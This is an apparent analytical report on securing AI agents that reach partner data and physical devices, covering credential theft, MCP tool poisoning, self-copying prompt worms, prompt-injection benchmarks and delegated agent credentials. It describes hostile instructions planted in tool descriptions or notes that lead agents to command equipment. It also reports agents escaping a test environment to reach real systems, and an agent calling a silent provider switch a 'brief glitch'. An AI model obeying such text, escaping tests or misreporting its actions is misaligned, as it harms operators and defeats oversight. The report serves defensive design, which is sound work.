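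*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thefts began by 8 August and continued until at least 18 August. The attacker exported large volumes of Salesforce data, including support cases and user records, then searched them for passwords, access keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data platform Snowflake. Google judged that the main purpose was to collect credentials. Any password that a customer had pasted into a support ticket could give the attacker access to another system. On a map of reach, a store of free text may therefore need authority edges as well as data edges.

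The number of victims is uncertain. The Hacker News (2025) and CyberScoop both cite Google's threat intelligence group for a figure of more than 700 organisations, but Google described them as "potentially impacted", which does not mean that theft was confirmed. CPO Magazine reported that Salesforce referred to a "small number of customers". Both descriptions may be accurate, because several hundred organisations could be a small share of Salesforce's customers.

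It also took time to establish which services were involved. Salesloft first indicated that customers without a Salesforce connection were safe. On 28 August Google confirmed that the attacker had also used tokens for Drift's e-mail connection to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts on 9 August. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised, which would have been the right assumption from the start.

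Two links stand out. The first is that anyone who held the tokens could use them from anywhere. Larsen and colleagues list 18 of the attacker's IP addresses as exit nodes of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have rejected that traffic. Binding each token to a private key on those servers would have been even stronger, unless the attacker had also stolen the key.

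The second is how long the tokens stayed valid. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known misuse. An advantage of the central connection was that revoking the tokens closed the route for every customer at once. However, each customer still had to find and replace the secrets the attacker had already copied.

### From one credential to a fleet of devices

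In February 2026 the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal wanted to steer a new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. Using an AI coding assistant, Azdoufal worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, extracted the token that proved ownership, and connected a home-made program. According to Lichtenberg (2026), the servers treated Azdoufal as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries.

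DroneXL (2026), drawing on reporting by The Verge, traces the fault to DJI's MQTT message broker. The broker checked that a client had a valid token but not which topics that client could read. A subscription with a wildcard, a symbol that matches many topics, therefore returned messages from every device. Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. The exposed data included live camera pictures, sound and floor plans of homes. Encryption between the devices and the servers did not prevent this, because the broker sent the data to Azdoufal's program as it would to any legitimate client.

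*Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as an example of what compromised credentials can do. That slightly misplaces the fault, because the token was genuine and its owner was using it, so replacing stolen tokens more quickly would not have helped.

The count is again approximate. Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* also quotes a social media post mentioning more than 10,000 robots. DJI's portable power stations ran on the same infrastructure and appeared in the data, which may explain some of the difference. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* gives no figure.

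DJI attributes the problem to a "backend validation issue" that its own staff found in late January, before two outside researchers reported it. It found no evidence that anyone had misused customers' data. DJI installed patches on 8 and 10 February. DroneXL reports that the first patch did not reach every server and that a separate serious flaw was still open on 17 February. In a later, undated statement, DJI describes the validation issue as fully resolved.

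A broker rule limiting a client with one vacuum's token to that vacuum's topics would have stopped this. The cold store's broker account for room 3 needs the same rule. A buyer cannot rely on certificates to show that the rule is missing. According to DJI, the Romo was already certified to the European consumer-device standard ETSI EN 303 645, the EU's EN 18031 requirements for radio equipment and a UL Solutions security scheme. The reviewer has to test for the rule by connecting with one device's credentials and requesting another device's data.

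### From one tool server to every agent that uses it

An agent that uses MCP trusts the results its tool servers return. Each server's tool descriptions also enter the model's input, where they can influence how the model uses tools from other servers.

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) surveys who might exploit this. A malicious developer can publish a server under a name that resembles a trusted one, or publish a harmless server, wait for people to adopt it, and then change its tools, which the security literature calls a "rug pull". Other attackers tamper with the installer or insert a rogue update. An intruder can also break into an honest developer's server and gain access to all its users. Under MCP, each server controls the tools it offers, and the survey finds that implementations have few uniform checks that those tools are still the ones people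 approved.

Suppose 25 warehouse agents use the same server to look up customs codes. Each agent has a reach of 140 endpoints, like the site agent counted earlier, and no two agents share an endpoint. An intruder changes the description of the customs tool so that it contains hostile instructions. Each agent picks up the new text when it next fetches the list, and if all of them obey, the intruder's reach is

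25 × 140 = 3,500 endpoints.

These numbers are invented, and the assumption that every agent obeys is a worst case. But the attack works even if the customs tool is read-only and has no access to the compressors, because the agents have that access. A reviewer who ranks tool servers by their own permissions would put this one near the bottom.

The evidence for this route comes more from analyses of weaknesses than from counts of victims. Gaire and colleagues compare MCP with browser extensions and the software registries npm and PyPI, which began as open systems. Malicious packages eventually forced the operators of those systems to introduce stronger signing, publisher verification and reputation checks. MCP will probably need similar measures, since agent developers install servers in much the same way.

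To prevent changes from being accepted automatically, the agent's software can store a fingerprint of each approved tool description and refuse a changed one until a person has reviewed it. This would have stopped the customs attack, but it would not stop a remote server that keeps its description and changes its behaviour, for example by copying each request to an attacker or returning hostile text in its results. Signed packages have a similar gap, because a signature identifies the publisher but offers little protection if the publisher is the attacker. An organisation can close part of the gap by running a reviewed copy of the server, so that the code changes only when its staff change it.

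If the remote server also stores its users' tokens, as Drift did, a single break-in gives an intruder both routes.

### From one agent to another

Research on this route began with self-copying prompts. Such a prompt gives an agent a harmful task and makes it repeat the prompt in its output. If another agent reads that output, the process starts again. Morris-II, a 2024 study named after the internet worm of 1988, applied the idea to AI assistants. Nassi and colleagues cite it as an example of spread between separate AI applications.

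The proposed Gemini worm spreads differently. The hostile e-mail makes the assistant collect contacts and messages and open a web address that carries them to the attacker. The attacker's server, rather than the assistant, then writes new e-mails to those contacts. Blocking the automatic opening of web addresses would therefore stop the spread, even if every assistant still obeyed the e-mail.

In the earlier calendar attack, one agent influenced another within a single product. For larger groups, most of the 2026 results come from the simulations and threshold calculations described above. On real hardware, Zhan and colleagues found that a home broker accepted commands with forged sender names, so an intruder on such a network may not need to compromise a second agent. None of this work documents an outbreak among the agents of separate companies. It would be wrong to design as if one were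 under way, but almost as wrong to assume that outbreaks will stay rare, because few companies have connected their agents to each other yet.

MCP also blurs the boundary between a tool server and another agent. Gaire and colleagues describe a coding agent that reaches a database agent through MCP and treats the database agent's tools as part of its own context. The coding agent may be unable to tell that a language model wrote the reply. A designer who draws the database agent as an ordinary tool will leave out the data edges that lead into it and the people who could write the text those edges carry.

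Agents should avoid exchanging free text where possible, because it can carry a self-copying prompt from one agent to another. If the distributor's agent accepts from the operator's agent only a room number, a temperature and a status code from a fixed list, such a prompt cannot spread through those messages. Some tasks need free text, and for those the receiving agent should have less power to act.

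### No case crossed all three layers

None of these attacks passed through a data space connector, an AI agent and a physical device. The three counted cases got this far:

| Case | Data space connector | AI agent | Physical device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini invitations | Not involved | Obeyed hostile text | Boiler, windows and lights |
| Salesloft Drift | Not involved | Its stored tokens, not its model | None |
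| DJI Romo | Not involved | Helped the finder write the program | Vacuums and power stations |

The Gemini study comes closest to an attack through all three layers, but it covered only two and was a controlled test. Each step of a full attack has worked separately, except for the passage through a connector. In the cold store, hostile text could arrive in a technician's note over a valid data space contract. The connector would deliver the note as agreed, so the attacker would not have to break it. The distributor's agent would then read the note and send the resulting command to the compressor with a genuine token.

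The absence of such a case is poor evidence that the connectors would have stopped one, because so few agents work inside data spaces that attackers have had almost nothing to attack.

### More attacks on familiar weaknesses

Attackers also use AI to look for these routes more persistently. On 24 November 2026 the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks across several sectors since September. In *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) attributes the rise to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs written for authorised security testing that attackers now combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These programs work faster and search more thoroughly than people, and they cost little to run.

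The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The second claim covers only attacks that somebody noticed. The agency calls the current frameworks noisy, which makes them easy to detect, and warns that later ones may be quieter. Martin's article gives no count of incidents, so the size of the rise is unknown.

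During one of OpenAI's own tests in July 2026, its agents left the test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from several developers reached real systems during security evaluations that summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

For a linked system, the finding makes ordinary maintenance more urgent. An unused token or a broker without topic permissions might once have gone unnoticed for years, and the NCSC now expects attackers to find such things in minutes. Azdoufal's experience fits this well: someone with an AI coding assistant and no hostile intent came across a fault that affected thousands of homes. Before buying any specialised protection for its agents, an organisation should do the following:

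- delete credentials that no running program needs, and shorten the life of the rest
- test that each broker account opens only its own topics
- search support tickets, comment fields and agents' saved notes for passwords
- rehearse revoking every token held by one vendor, and time it

This work would have blocked the Romo access and reduced the damage from Drift. It does less against an invitation with a hostile title, because that attack uses valid credentials and permitted channels throughout. Even then, ordinary access control determines what the deceived agent can do next. In August 2026 the NCSC urged organisations to isolate their agents from other systems, supervise them and restrict their access (Mascellino, 2026, *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

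"Not novel" may not be reassuring for long. On 1 December, a week after its report, the NCSC published a second warning. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, which contained no deliberately planted flaw. Models with that ability could attack weaknesses that have no patch yet. The NCSC advised exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing patches within hours. A data space connector must be reachable from its partners' networks, often over the internet, so its operator can only partly follow the first recommendation and depends more on fast patching.

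## Choosing where agents run and how they reach data and devices

An organisation that wants to expose fewer systems to the internet has to decide early where its agents will run. Zhan and colleagues distinguish three deployment patterns:

- *Cloud-hosted.* The model and the program that runs its loop are in a cloud provider's data centre, and commands reach the devices over the internet. There is one place to enforce rules and keep logs. But all the readings and reasoning leave the site, and a broken internet connection cuts the agent off from its devices.
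- *Local.* Several agents run on machines near the devices and coordinate through a message broker on the same network. In normal operation nothing needs to leave the site. An intruder has more machines to attack, however, no single point enforces the rules, and small machines cannot run every safeguard.
- *Hybrid.* Local agents handle quick actions and a cloud model does the heavy reasoning. Unless the designer divides the work carefully, the result has the weaknesses of both.

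### One home, three agents

Zhan and colleagues took their measurements on a home-automation system in daily use. It ran on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, and began with three agents:

| Machine | Job | Agent's model |
|---|---|---|
| Mac mini | Coordinates the other agents and runs the message broker | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Android phone | Mobile agent | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Intel NUC, a small desktop computer | Connects the broker to the devices | GPT-5.2 |

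The devices were five lamps, three smart switches, two motion sensors, a camera, a speaker and a microphone. A virtual private network linked the machines, and every message between agents passed through the broker. The agents used MQTT because the devices already did, but the researchers do not recommend it as a protocol for agents.

They assumed an attacker with one of three abilities: reaching the network remotely, for example with stolen credentials; getting hold of a machine such as the phone; or running a rogue agent inside the system. They left out prompt injection and supply-chain attacks as separate problems, although their own example of a rogue agent arrives in a tampered add-on. They then identified five attack surfaces:

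1. *Forged origin.* The sender's name in a message is whatever the sender wrote there.
2. *Diverging records.* Agents pass each other full copies of shared information, and the copies drift apart.
3. *Lost trust.* Obvious forgeries can make an agent distrust the whole channel, including genuine commands from its operator.
4. *Silent cloud fallback.* When a model fails, the framework may send the agent's data to an outside provider without telling anyone.
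5. *Late records.* A device acts before the log shows it, and the delay grows when the network fails.

The first three share a cause, a message channel that does not authenticate anyone, and Zhan and colleagues accept that they could be counted as one. The researchers discovered the second and third by accident. One agent took part in an experiment through the broker, but its chat session with the operator had no record of it. After a round of forgery tests, the coordinating agent refused legitimate commands until a person vouched for them over Telegram, a messaging app. To keep the copies from diverging, the researchers later added an agent that keeps one shared, versioned record. This agent issues no commands and holds no device credentials, so an intruder who took it over could falsify the record but would not gain credentials to operate devices.

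### Fast records that anyone can forge

Messages of up to 1 KB took about 23 ms on average to travel from the Mac mini to the phone and back, over 150 trials for each message size. Zhan and colleagues treat this round-trip time as the delay before a command appears in the log. They conclude that a monitor could catch a bad command in time, since a door lock takes about 500 ms to move and a motorised valve takes one or two seconds.

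But they timed only messages, not a lock or any other device. If the record of a lock command arrived as quickly, a monitor would have about 475 ms left to judge the command and get a cancellation to the lock. A fixed rule can do that in time, but a language model probably cannot. A cold store takes much longer to warm up than a lock takes to operate, so there the timing matters less than whether the record is true.

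The researchers audited 100 commands from cooperating agents, and all of them carried complete details of who had sent what, when and why. The researchers then sent the broker four kinds of bad message: one without a sender, one under another agent's name, a replay of an old command, and a command published directly to a safety topic. The broker accepted all four, so a complete log can still contain false entries.

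Zhan and colleagues attribute this to running agents locally, but it depends more on how the broker is configured. The broker would be just as open if a cloud-hosted agent sent its commands through it, and message signing and broker permissions would help in either case.

### Zero bytes out, from agents with hosted models

The researchers recorded all network traffic on the NUC during a ten-minute session of 50 messages, 200 sensor readings and 30 light commands. None of it went to an outside address. Ten calls to OpenAI's cloud service, made for comparison, sent 64,981 bytes to three outside addresses.

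The zero is hard to reconcile with the table of models, because all three models are hosted by their makers, and Zhan and colleagues state that model calls went over the internet to cloud providers. The explanation seems to be that the capture covered only one machine, during operations that apparently needed no model call from it. This shows that the device traffic stayed inside the home, but not that the agents' reasoning did, and a model that reasons about a house has to receive some of the readings from it. So by the study's own definitions, the testbed was a hybrid.

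The cloud figure has problems too. The researchers acknowledge that the ten calls did not do the same work as the 280 operations. Their discussion mentions 65 KB per planning cycle, while the measurement works out at 6.5 KB per call. Byte counts are also a rough measure of exposure, since a few bytes can contain a password.

*IoT-MCP* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) has the same ambiguity. It connected a model to 22 types of sensor through MCP servers described as edge-deployed, meaning close to the devices. The servers responded in 205 ms on average, but the model used in the main tests, Claude 3.5 Haiku, runs in the cloud. A buyer who is offered a "local" or "edge" agent should ask separately where the model, the tool servers, the broker and the logs are, and should check the answers by recording traffic where the site meets the internet.

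### A silent change of provider

Zhan and colleagues provoked a fallback by sending the phone's agent 109 KB of sensor data, which they say exceeded its model's capacity. The framework passed the request to Anthropic's cloud service. The agent reported only a "brief glitch", the broker's traffic looked normal, and no log recorded the switch. The researchers found it only because they were monitoring the network and saw ten look-ups of Anthropic's address, where there had been none before.

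They describe this as a local model falling back to the cloud. Since they list the phone's model as Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google hosts, the request may well have moved from one cloud provider to another. That makes the finding weaker evidence about local models, but it is still serious for members of a data space. If the distributor's agent did the same, it would send the operator's temperatures to a company not named in any contract, without anyone at the distributor having decided to send them. An outsider could cause this with a large enough input.

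Zhan and colleagues suggest blocking the fallback for sensitive data, or marking it in the log, but tested neither. A firewall rule that lets the agent's machine contact only listed addresses would block it, so an input that would have caused a leak would stop the agent instead. In the cold store that is usually the better failure, because the compressor's controller keeps holding the last set point. However, anyone who can send oversized inputs could then stop the agent.

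### Thirty-six seconds without Wi-Fi

After the researchers switched off the phone's Wi-Fi, the phone took 35.7 seconds to start communicating again over a backup connection. Restoring the network took 33.6 seconds of that. In a separate test, reconnecting to the broker took 9.3 ms on average, so a faster broker would not have noticeably shortened the delay.

During the gap, nobody can monitor the phone or send it a command, and the record of anything it did just beforehand arrives late. The phone cannot send commands through the broker either, so the danger is greatest where an agent also has a direct route to a device, such as Bluetooth.

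The backup in this test was a USB link meant for software developers. Zhan and colleagues call the result an upper bound because a phone would normally switch to a mobile network, which would probably be faster. That holds only where there is a mobile signal, and a cold room with insulated metal walls may have none. A wired machine is a better host for an agent that commands machinery. Cloud-hosted agents all lose contact with the site's devices at once when its internet connection fails. The study did not time that gap.

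### Does location matter more than the model?

Zhan and colleagues conclude that deployment architecture, rather than the design of the model or its prompt, is "the primary determinant of security posture". Their study cannot establish this because they tested no model-level defences and left out prompt injection, which many of those defences are meant to stop.

Other work shows that an agent's vulnerability depends a good deal on its model. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to attack agents with hostile text. Attackers got the agent to take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 1–3% on more robust models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Those models are no longer current, but there is no reason to think that the differences between models have disappeared.

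The program around the model also affects whether attacks succeed. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Hostile text succeeded in 16.66% of attempts when the agents had no defence. It never succeeded in 13,935 attempts against a program that finalises every write action before the agent reads any outside text, and that allows only recipients, amounts and other targets the user has stated. However, the agents completed far fewer of the attacked tasks with this defence, 29.0% compared with 50.2% without it.

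This supports the claim about architecture only if the word means how the software is arranged, rather than where it runs, since the same program would work in a data centre. Location determines who sees the data and what happens when a connection fails, but it has little to do with whether an agent obeys a stranger's note. An agent in the warehouse with no internet access can still set the freezer to −5 °C because a delivery note contained that instruction.

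### What a local model gives up

Running the model locally usually means using a smaller one. *Multi-agent LLMs on the Cloud-Edge-IoT Continuum* (Moghaddam, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of agents spread across clouds, local machines and devices. Of these, 29 used physical hardware, mostly with open models of fewer than 8 billion parameters.

Some defences stop working when an agent moves to a local model. Several published defences have the agent's own model write a security policy or program, which ordinary code then enforces. Xu and colleagues tested four of them. With Progent, attacks got through on 14 of the 15 models. With CaMeL, almost no attacks succeeded, but 68% of the programs one model wrote would not run. Buying a bigger local machine to run a larger model may not solve this. Within the two model families they compared by size, larger models followed hostile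 instructions more often, and two of the four defences let more attacks through.

Privacy is the usual reason for accepting these drawbacks, yet only two of the 45 studies measured it directly. Neither reports the delay and expense figures needed to judge the tradeoff. The others mostly treat keeping data on site as privacy protection in itself.

A hybrid can reserve the stronger model for the tasks that need it. The reference design in *Agentic IoT* (Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök, 2026) is a hybrid that runs small models on the devices, makes urgent decisions about several devices on local servers, and does long-term planning in the cloud. This is compatible with the warning that hybrids inherit both sets of weaknesses, as long as someone sets a sound rule for what goes to the cloud.

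Moghaddam and colleagues found ten studies of systems that send only some work to the cloud, depending on its difficulty, its urgency, the sensitivity of the data or the local model's confidence. Each study built its own rule and none compared it with another's, so the best rule remains unknown. For security, outsiders should not be able to trigger a transfer. If long or difficult inputs go to the cloud automatically, whoever writes the input decides what leaves the site. A rule based on the type of data is safer. For example, it could allow room temperatures to be sent but keep a partner's notes on site.

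### Copying partner data in

The agent also needs a way to reach its partners' data. Under the "dataspace first" pattern in the *IDSA Rulebook*, the agent can receive a copy of the data or query it live. The "agent first" pattern also lets the agent negotiate access itself.

A copy suits a fully local agent because the agent needs no outside connection once the copy has arrived. The provider never sees what the agent looks up, but it exposes the whole agreed data set to the consumer's staff, agents, backups and intruders. Hostile text also stays in the copy, so a single technician's note containing such text may reach the agent every time it searches the records.

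Once data has been delivered, only the consumer can enforce the rules. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) explains that a typical connector can refuse a transfer but does not alter the data it passes on. A duty to anonymise the data, or to delete it after thirty days, therefore has no effect until the consumer carries it out. Steinbuss and colleagues advise treating compliance as "probabilistic unless directly observable".

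They also suggest matching enforcement to the sensitivity of the data. Monitoring and legal remedies are enough for low-sensitivity data. Medium-sensitivity data needs thorough logs, regular automated checks and perhaps independent observers. High-sensitivity data needs strong technical controls such as confined computing, which allows the data to be processed only inside a sealed environment. They give shipping information as an example of medium sensitivity and machine operation data as an example of high sensitivity, so by that guidance a plain copy is a poor choice for compressor data.

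The readings go out of date, and an old reading of −19 °C looks the same as a new one. Suppose the distributor refreshes its copy every hour and a failed compressor lets the room warm by 3 °C an hour. Just before an update, the agent's figure is almost 3 °C too low. The program that runs the agent should check the time of each reading and withhold any that are too old. Permission to use the data can also end. Ending the contract stops the next delivery, but the consumer keeps its existing copies until it deletes them.

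### Querying it live

For live queries, the provider runs an MCP server in its data plane that must accept requests from other companies' agents. According to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026), an MCP server holds the credentials for the systems behind it and executes requests in its own context. An intruder who takes over the server can access everything those credentials allow, so in the cold store the server's account should have read access to room 3 and no other permissions. The provider also sees every query a consumer sends, so a distributor that checks room 3 before each delivery reveals its delivery schedule.

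The main advantage is that the provider can check every query, limit how many it answers and stop answering at any time. It can also answer questions instead of releasing documents. Once it sends an answer, the provider depends on the consumer again, because the MCP specification leaves policy enforcement and consent to the host application, as *AgentBound* (2025) describes.

MCP does not force the provider to use its advantage either, since the specification makes OAuth login optional. Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, confirmed 640 MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026 and tested 414, of which 91.8% had no OAuth login. Of 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 41.6% were gone by the next scan three days later. Many were probably experiments, so the figures are weak evidence about servers behind a data space contract. They do suggest that when a team puts a server online and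 leaves security for later, the server often runs without OAuth login.

Live queries return current readings, but the approval behind them can be out of date, because a token may outlive the membership or contract that justified it. Steinbuss and colleagues want every stored trust decision to have an expiry date, and they recommend rechecking credentials at each use for highly sensitive data. Tool descriptions can also change after the companies have signed a contract. The July 2026 MCP specification, quoted in *SoK: PIAtlas*, tells developers to treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A data space contract establishes who runs the server but doesn't guarantee the text the server provides.

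This route usually fails visibly, with an error or an unanswered query. The risk is that the agent's model then reuses an earlier temperature still in its input. The surrounding program should mark the reading as missing and block set-point commands until a new reading arrives.

The Rulebook also allows the consumer to send code to the provider, so that the data stays where it is. The provider then has to run another company's program, and the consumer may have to reveal its methods. For highly sensitive data, this may still be the only arrangement both sides accept.

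### Letting the agent negotiate

An organisation that lets its agent negotiate access puts its own power to make commitments at risk. An agent cannot be a party to a contract, as *Subjects, Not Authors* points out, so the agreement binds the organisation even when the process that handles the data is several delegations away. The agent also takes in text from new outside sources when it reads the catalogues of companies it has never dealt with.

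In *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*, Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026) built a prototype with one consumer, three providers and 30 data sets. Some data sets were traps that held the right data on the wrong terms, such as a price over the budget. A locally hosted model read the terms and chose an offer, and the consumer's connector then carried out the negotiation. The system completed 89% of 600 runs without breaking a policy. Requests in technical language succeeded up to 98% of the time, compared with 72% for casual ones.

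A second set of 600 runs tested rules about the consumer's location. The system blocked every unauthorised request. A separate agent that checked the outcomes misjudged roughly 1% of the blocked requests, but the logs showed that no data had moved.

The provider's protection did not depend on the model, because its control plane checked signed credentials for the consumer's location and type of organisation before applying the policy. Other designs should copy this, but a credential can't prove what a company will do with the data, so the provider still relies on the consumer to declare its purpose. The traps were offers with unsuitable terms, so the result is little evidence about offers with hostile instructions hidden in them.

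*Autonomous AI agents acting safely within governed data-sharing environments* (Turkmayali, 2026) describes a pilot by NEC and EverySense Japan in which a buyer's agent and a seller's agent negotiated data characteristics, sharing conditions and price. They reached agreement about 95% of the time, in around 80 seconds. These figures don't measure whether the terms were good, since an agent that conceded every point would always reach agreement. The pilot left any binding contract to the companies, and in IDSA's account of negotiation agents a person approves the final agreement. Organisations should keep that step. Turkmayali acknowledges that there is still no agreed specification for declaring what an organisation has delegated to its agent.

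A refused negotiation is visible and mostly harmless, but a bad one produces a valid contract, and the first sign of trouble may be an invoice or a partner's complaint. Agreements also outlast the tasks that prompted them. An agent that needs one week of temperature readings may leave behind a contract, a token and a data feed that run for a year, so every agreement it proposes should have an end date.

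### Matching the design to the task

The distributor's agent reads one temperature and occasionally changes one set point. A wired local machine with live queries and no power to negotiate is probably the best fit. If the agent needs a hosted model, the contract with the operator should name the company that hosts it. Other tasks lead to different choices:

| Task or constraint | Where the agent runs | Route to partner data | Test before relying on it |
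|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on past, low-sensitivity data | Cloud or local | Copy | Do copies disappear when the contract ends? |
| Commands that depend on a current reading | Local, on a wired machine | Live query | Does the agent stop when the reading is missing or old? |
| Work that must continue without internet | Local, including the model | Copy with an age limit | Unplug the connection and watch |
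| Data that must not leave the site | Local, with outside model services blocked | Copy, if the contract allows one | Send an oversized input and record traffic at the site's edge |
| Reasoning too hard for a local model | Hybrid | Live query for only the fields needed | Can an outsider's text decide what goes to the cloud? |
| Data too sensitive for the provider to release | At the provider, in a sealed environment | Code sent to the data | What can the results reveal? |
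| Data from a company with no contract | Any of the three | Agent negotiates, a person approves | Can the agent commit the organisation without that approval? |

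## Giving each agent its own identity and limited authority

An agent has to present a credential before it can read a partner's data or command a device, wherever it runs. It is easiest to reuse an existing credential, such as a quality manager's login or the service account of an old reporting script, because the agent then works from the first day and nobody has to ask the partner for anything.

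### Borrowed credentials

Suppose the distributor's agent logs in to the operator's systems as the quality manager. The agent only needs to read one temperature, but it can now do everything the manager can: read data from every room that holds the distributor's fish, sign off deliveries and change contact details. The login probably lasts until the manager leaves the company. The operator's log records the manager's name for both the manager's and the agent's requests, so after an incident neither company can tell whether a person or the agent raised the set point. The operator also cannot block the agent without blocking the manager. The Salesloft Drift thefts showed how much an intruder can access with tokens stored by one vendor.

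The available tools encourage this. *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* (2026), a proposal submitted to the internet standards body IETF, notes that many servers do not support delegation, and that no standard lets an agent use a credential on those servers without seeing the raw password or key. OAuth permissions are also coarse. They can usually allow an agent to use Google Drive, but not restrict it to reading one file until a certain time. An OAuth extension allows finer permissions but has no agreed vocabulary for agents.

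An agent needs its own identity and less authority than the person or company it works for. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* calls this narrowing of authority "attenuation" and recommends delegating only the minimum the purpose requires. Organisations sometimes give an agent its own identity without limiting its authority. A separate account with all the manager's permissions would make the log accurate, but an intruder who took over the agent could do just as much damage.

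### IDSA's delegated credential

IDSA described a credential for agents in a position paper of July 2026. According to Turkmayali, the paper's editor, the Delegated Agent Participant ID is a signed credential that links a running agent to the organisation legally liable for it. A connector verifies six elements before any data transaction begins. A valid signature on each one still leaves something open:

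| Element | In the cold store | What the signature leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation | The distributor's own identifier | Whether the distributor still controls the agent |
| Agent instance | An identifier for this morning's session | Whether an intruder has taken over the session |
| Model | The model that does the reasoning | Whether that model is the one answering |
| Tool registry profile | A temperature query and a set-point command | Whether a tool has changed since |
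| Purpose scope | Quality control | What the distributor does with the readings |
| Assurance level | A trust tier backed by test certificates | How the agent handles text unlike the tests |

The credential's model entry is the easiest to get wrong by accident. After a silent change of provider, like the one Zhan and colleagues caused, the credential would still be valid but would name the wrong model.

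The design separates three identities because they change at different speeds. A company's legal identity is permanent, an agent's identity lasts for one task and session, and a tool or service's identity changes with its software version. The operator should therefore be able to end one suspicious session without expelling the distributor from the data space.

If an agent gives a task to a second agent at another company, the second agent inherits the first one's purpose scope and assurance level. Usage policies, sandboxing rules and legal liability also pass down the chain. Turkmayali concludes that no sub-agent can reach data that the first organisation was not authorised to handle.

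That limit is useful but loose, because the second agent can have as much authority as the first. A helper that only converts units could receive everything the first agent may read for quality control. An assurance level is also odd to inherit, since it rests on tests of a particular agent. The first agent's level makes sense as an upper limit, but if a connector treated it as a grant, an untested agent would get the same level as a tested one.

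The credential builds on mechanisms that data spaces already have, but there is still no specification for declaring a delegation or for governing long chains of delegations. The pilots Turkmayali describes don't fill this gap. One is RoX, a German robotics consortium that already runs a data space. Deutsche Telekom's *IDSA's Dataspaces and AI* describes RoX's agents as a future prospect, so RoX has not yet tested how a credential for them would work in practice.

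### A decision on every action

*Subjects, Not Authors*, a September 2026 paper by Lee and Lee of the Korea Trade Network, proposes an alternative that makes the agent a party to the usage policy. The existing policy decision point then evaluates each action the agent attempts. ODRL has always permitted this, since its definition of a party includes an agent, but Lee and Lee found no data space that does it. Despite its name, the "ParticipantAgent" class in Eclipse Dataspace Components represents a company.

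The two designs differ as follows. The entries for IDSA partly reflect Lee and Lee's reading of a proposal that nobody has fully specified.

| | IDSA's delegated credential | Lee and Lee's per-action decision |
|---|---|---|
| Time of decision | Once, before the transaction | Before every action |
| What decides | A credential check and the policy decision point | The policy decision point alone |
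| Revocation | One agent's credential | The agreement, with every agent under it |
| If the deciding service fails | Agents already admitted can continue | Every action stops |

An agent may pass a credential check and later read a note with hostile instructions. Checking each action as the agent attempts it can block what it tries next, if the policy forbids that action. Neither kind of check catches a harmful combination of actions that are each permitted. Turkmayali lists such combinations among the problems that agents create for data spaces. Lee and Lee consider them probably the most important threat, but leave the problem unsolved because their decision point keeps no record of earlier steps.

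An agent's credential can conflict with the operator's policy. Suppose the operator narrows its policy from rooms 1–3 to room 3, but the credential still describes the wider task. If the connector requires both to agree, it refuses the request. If either is enough, the agent keeps access that the operator meant to remove. Lee and Lee avoid this conflict by letting only one component decide, but then no second component can catch its errors.

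If the distributor runs three agents under one agreement, the operator can stop a compromised one only by revoking or amending the agreement. Revoking it also stops the other two, perhaps including the one that collects proof of temperature. A separate credential for each agent is better here because the operator can revoke just one. In either design, revocation works only if something checks for it, and a decision point that caches recent answers to save time will keep allowing actions until the cache expires.

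*Data spaces provide the governance layer AI needs* (Turkmayali, 2026) presents local verification as an advantage because a participant can check a credential without contacting its issuer. But Steinbuss and colleagues note that some cases need a near real-time check for revocation, which may require contacting the issuer. Local verification therefore offers the least advantage when participants need to detect revocation quickly.

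Lee and Lee measured the delay on a test installation of Eclipse Dataspace Components. A decision before each action added a median of 20 milliseconds per tool call, and about one second to a plan of fifty steps. They call this a real drawback, but it may be minor for an agent whose language model takes seconds to answer. In the device data space described below, one group of questions took 13 seconds each on average, with five tool calls. Five decisions would have added about 0.1 seconds, or less than 1%. Outages are the more serious objection because, although the cold store can withstand one, other processes may have no fallback.

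The per-action design isn't ready to install either. The standard connector's decision point receives the participant, the agreement and the time, but not the field requested, the purpose or the number of hand-overs. Lee and Lee therefore ran these decisions in their own programs, outside the connector.

Combining the two designs looks better than using either alone. The delegated credential would identify the agent making the request and who is responsible for it, and the policy decision point would still make every decision. The operator could then cut off one agent by revoking its credential, provided the decision point checks for revocation each time. Nobody has tested this arrangement, and like the per-action design, it depends on a working decision point.

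### A limit on sub-agents set by the data's owner

An agent often splits a task among helpers. In most delegation systems, the agent decides how much of its authority to pass on. Lee and Lee argue that in a data space the owner of the data should have a say, since it agreed to deal with one company and knows nothing about that company's helpers. ODRL has no term for limiting this delegation. Its closest terms apply when the data itself moves to a third party, but a helper may act on data that stays with the provider.

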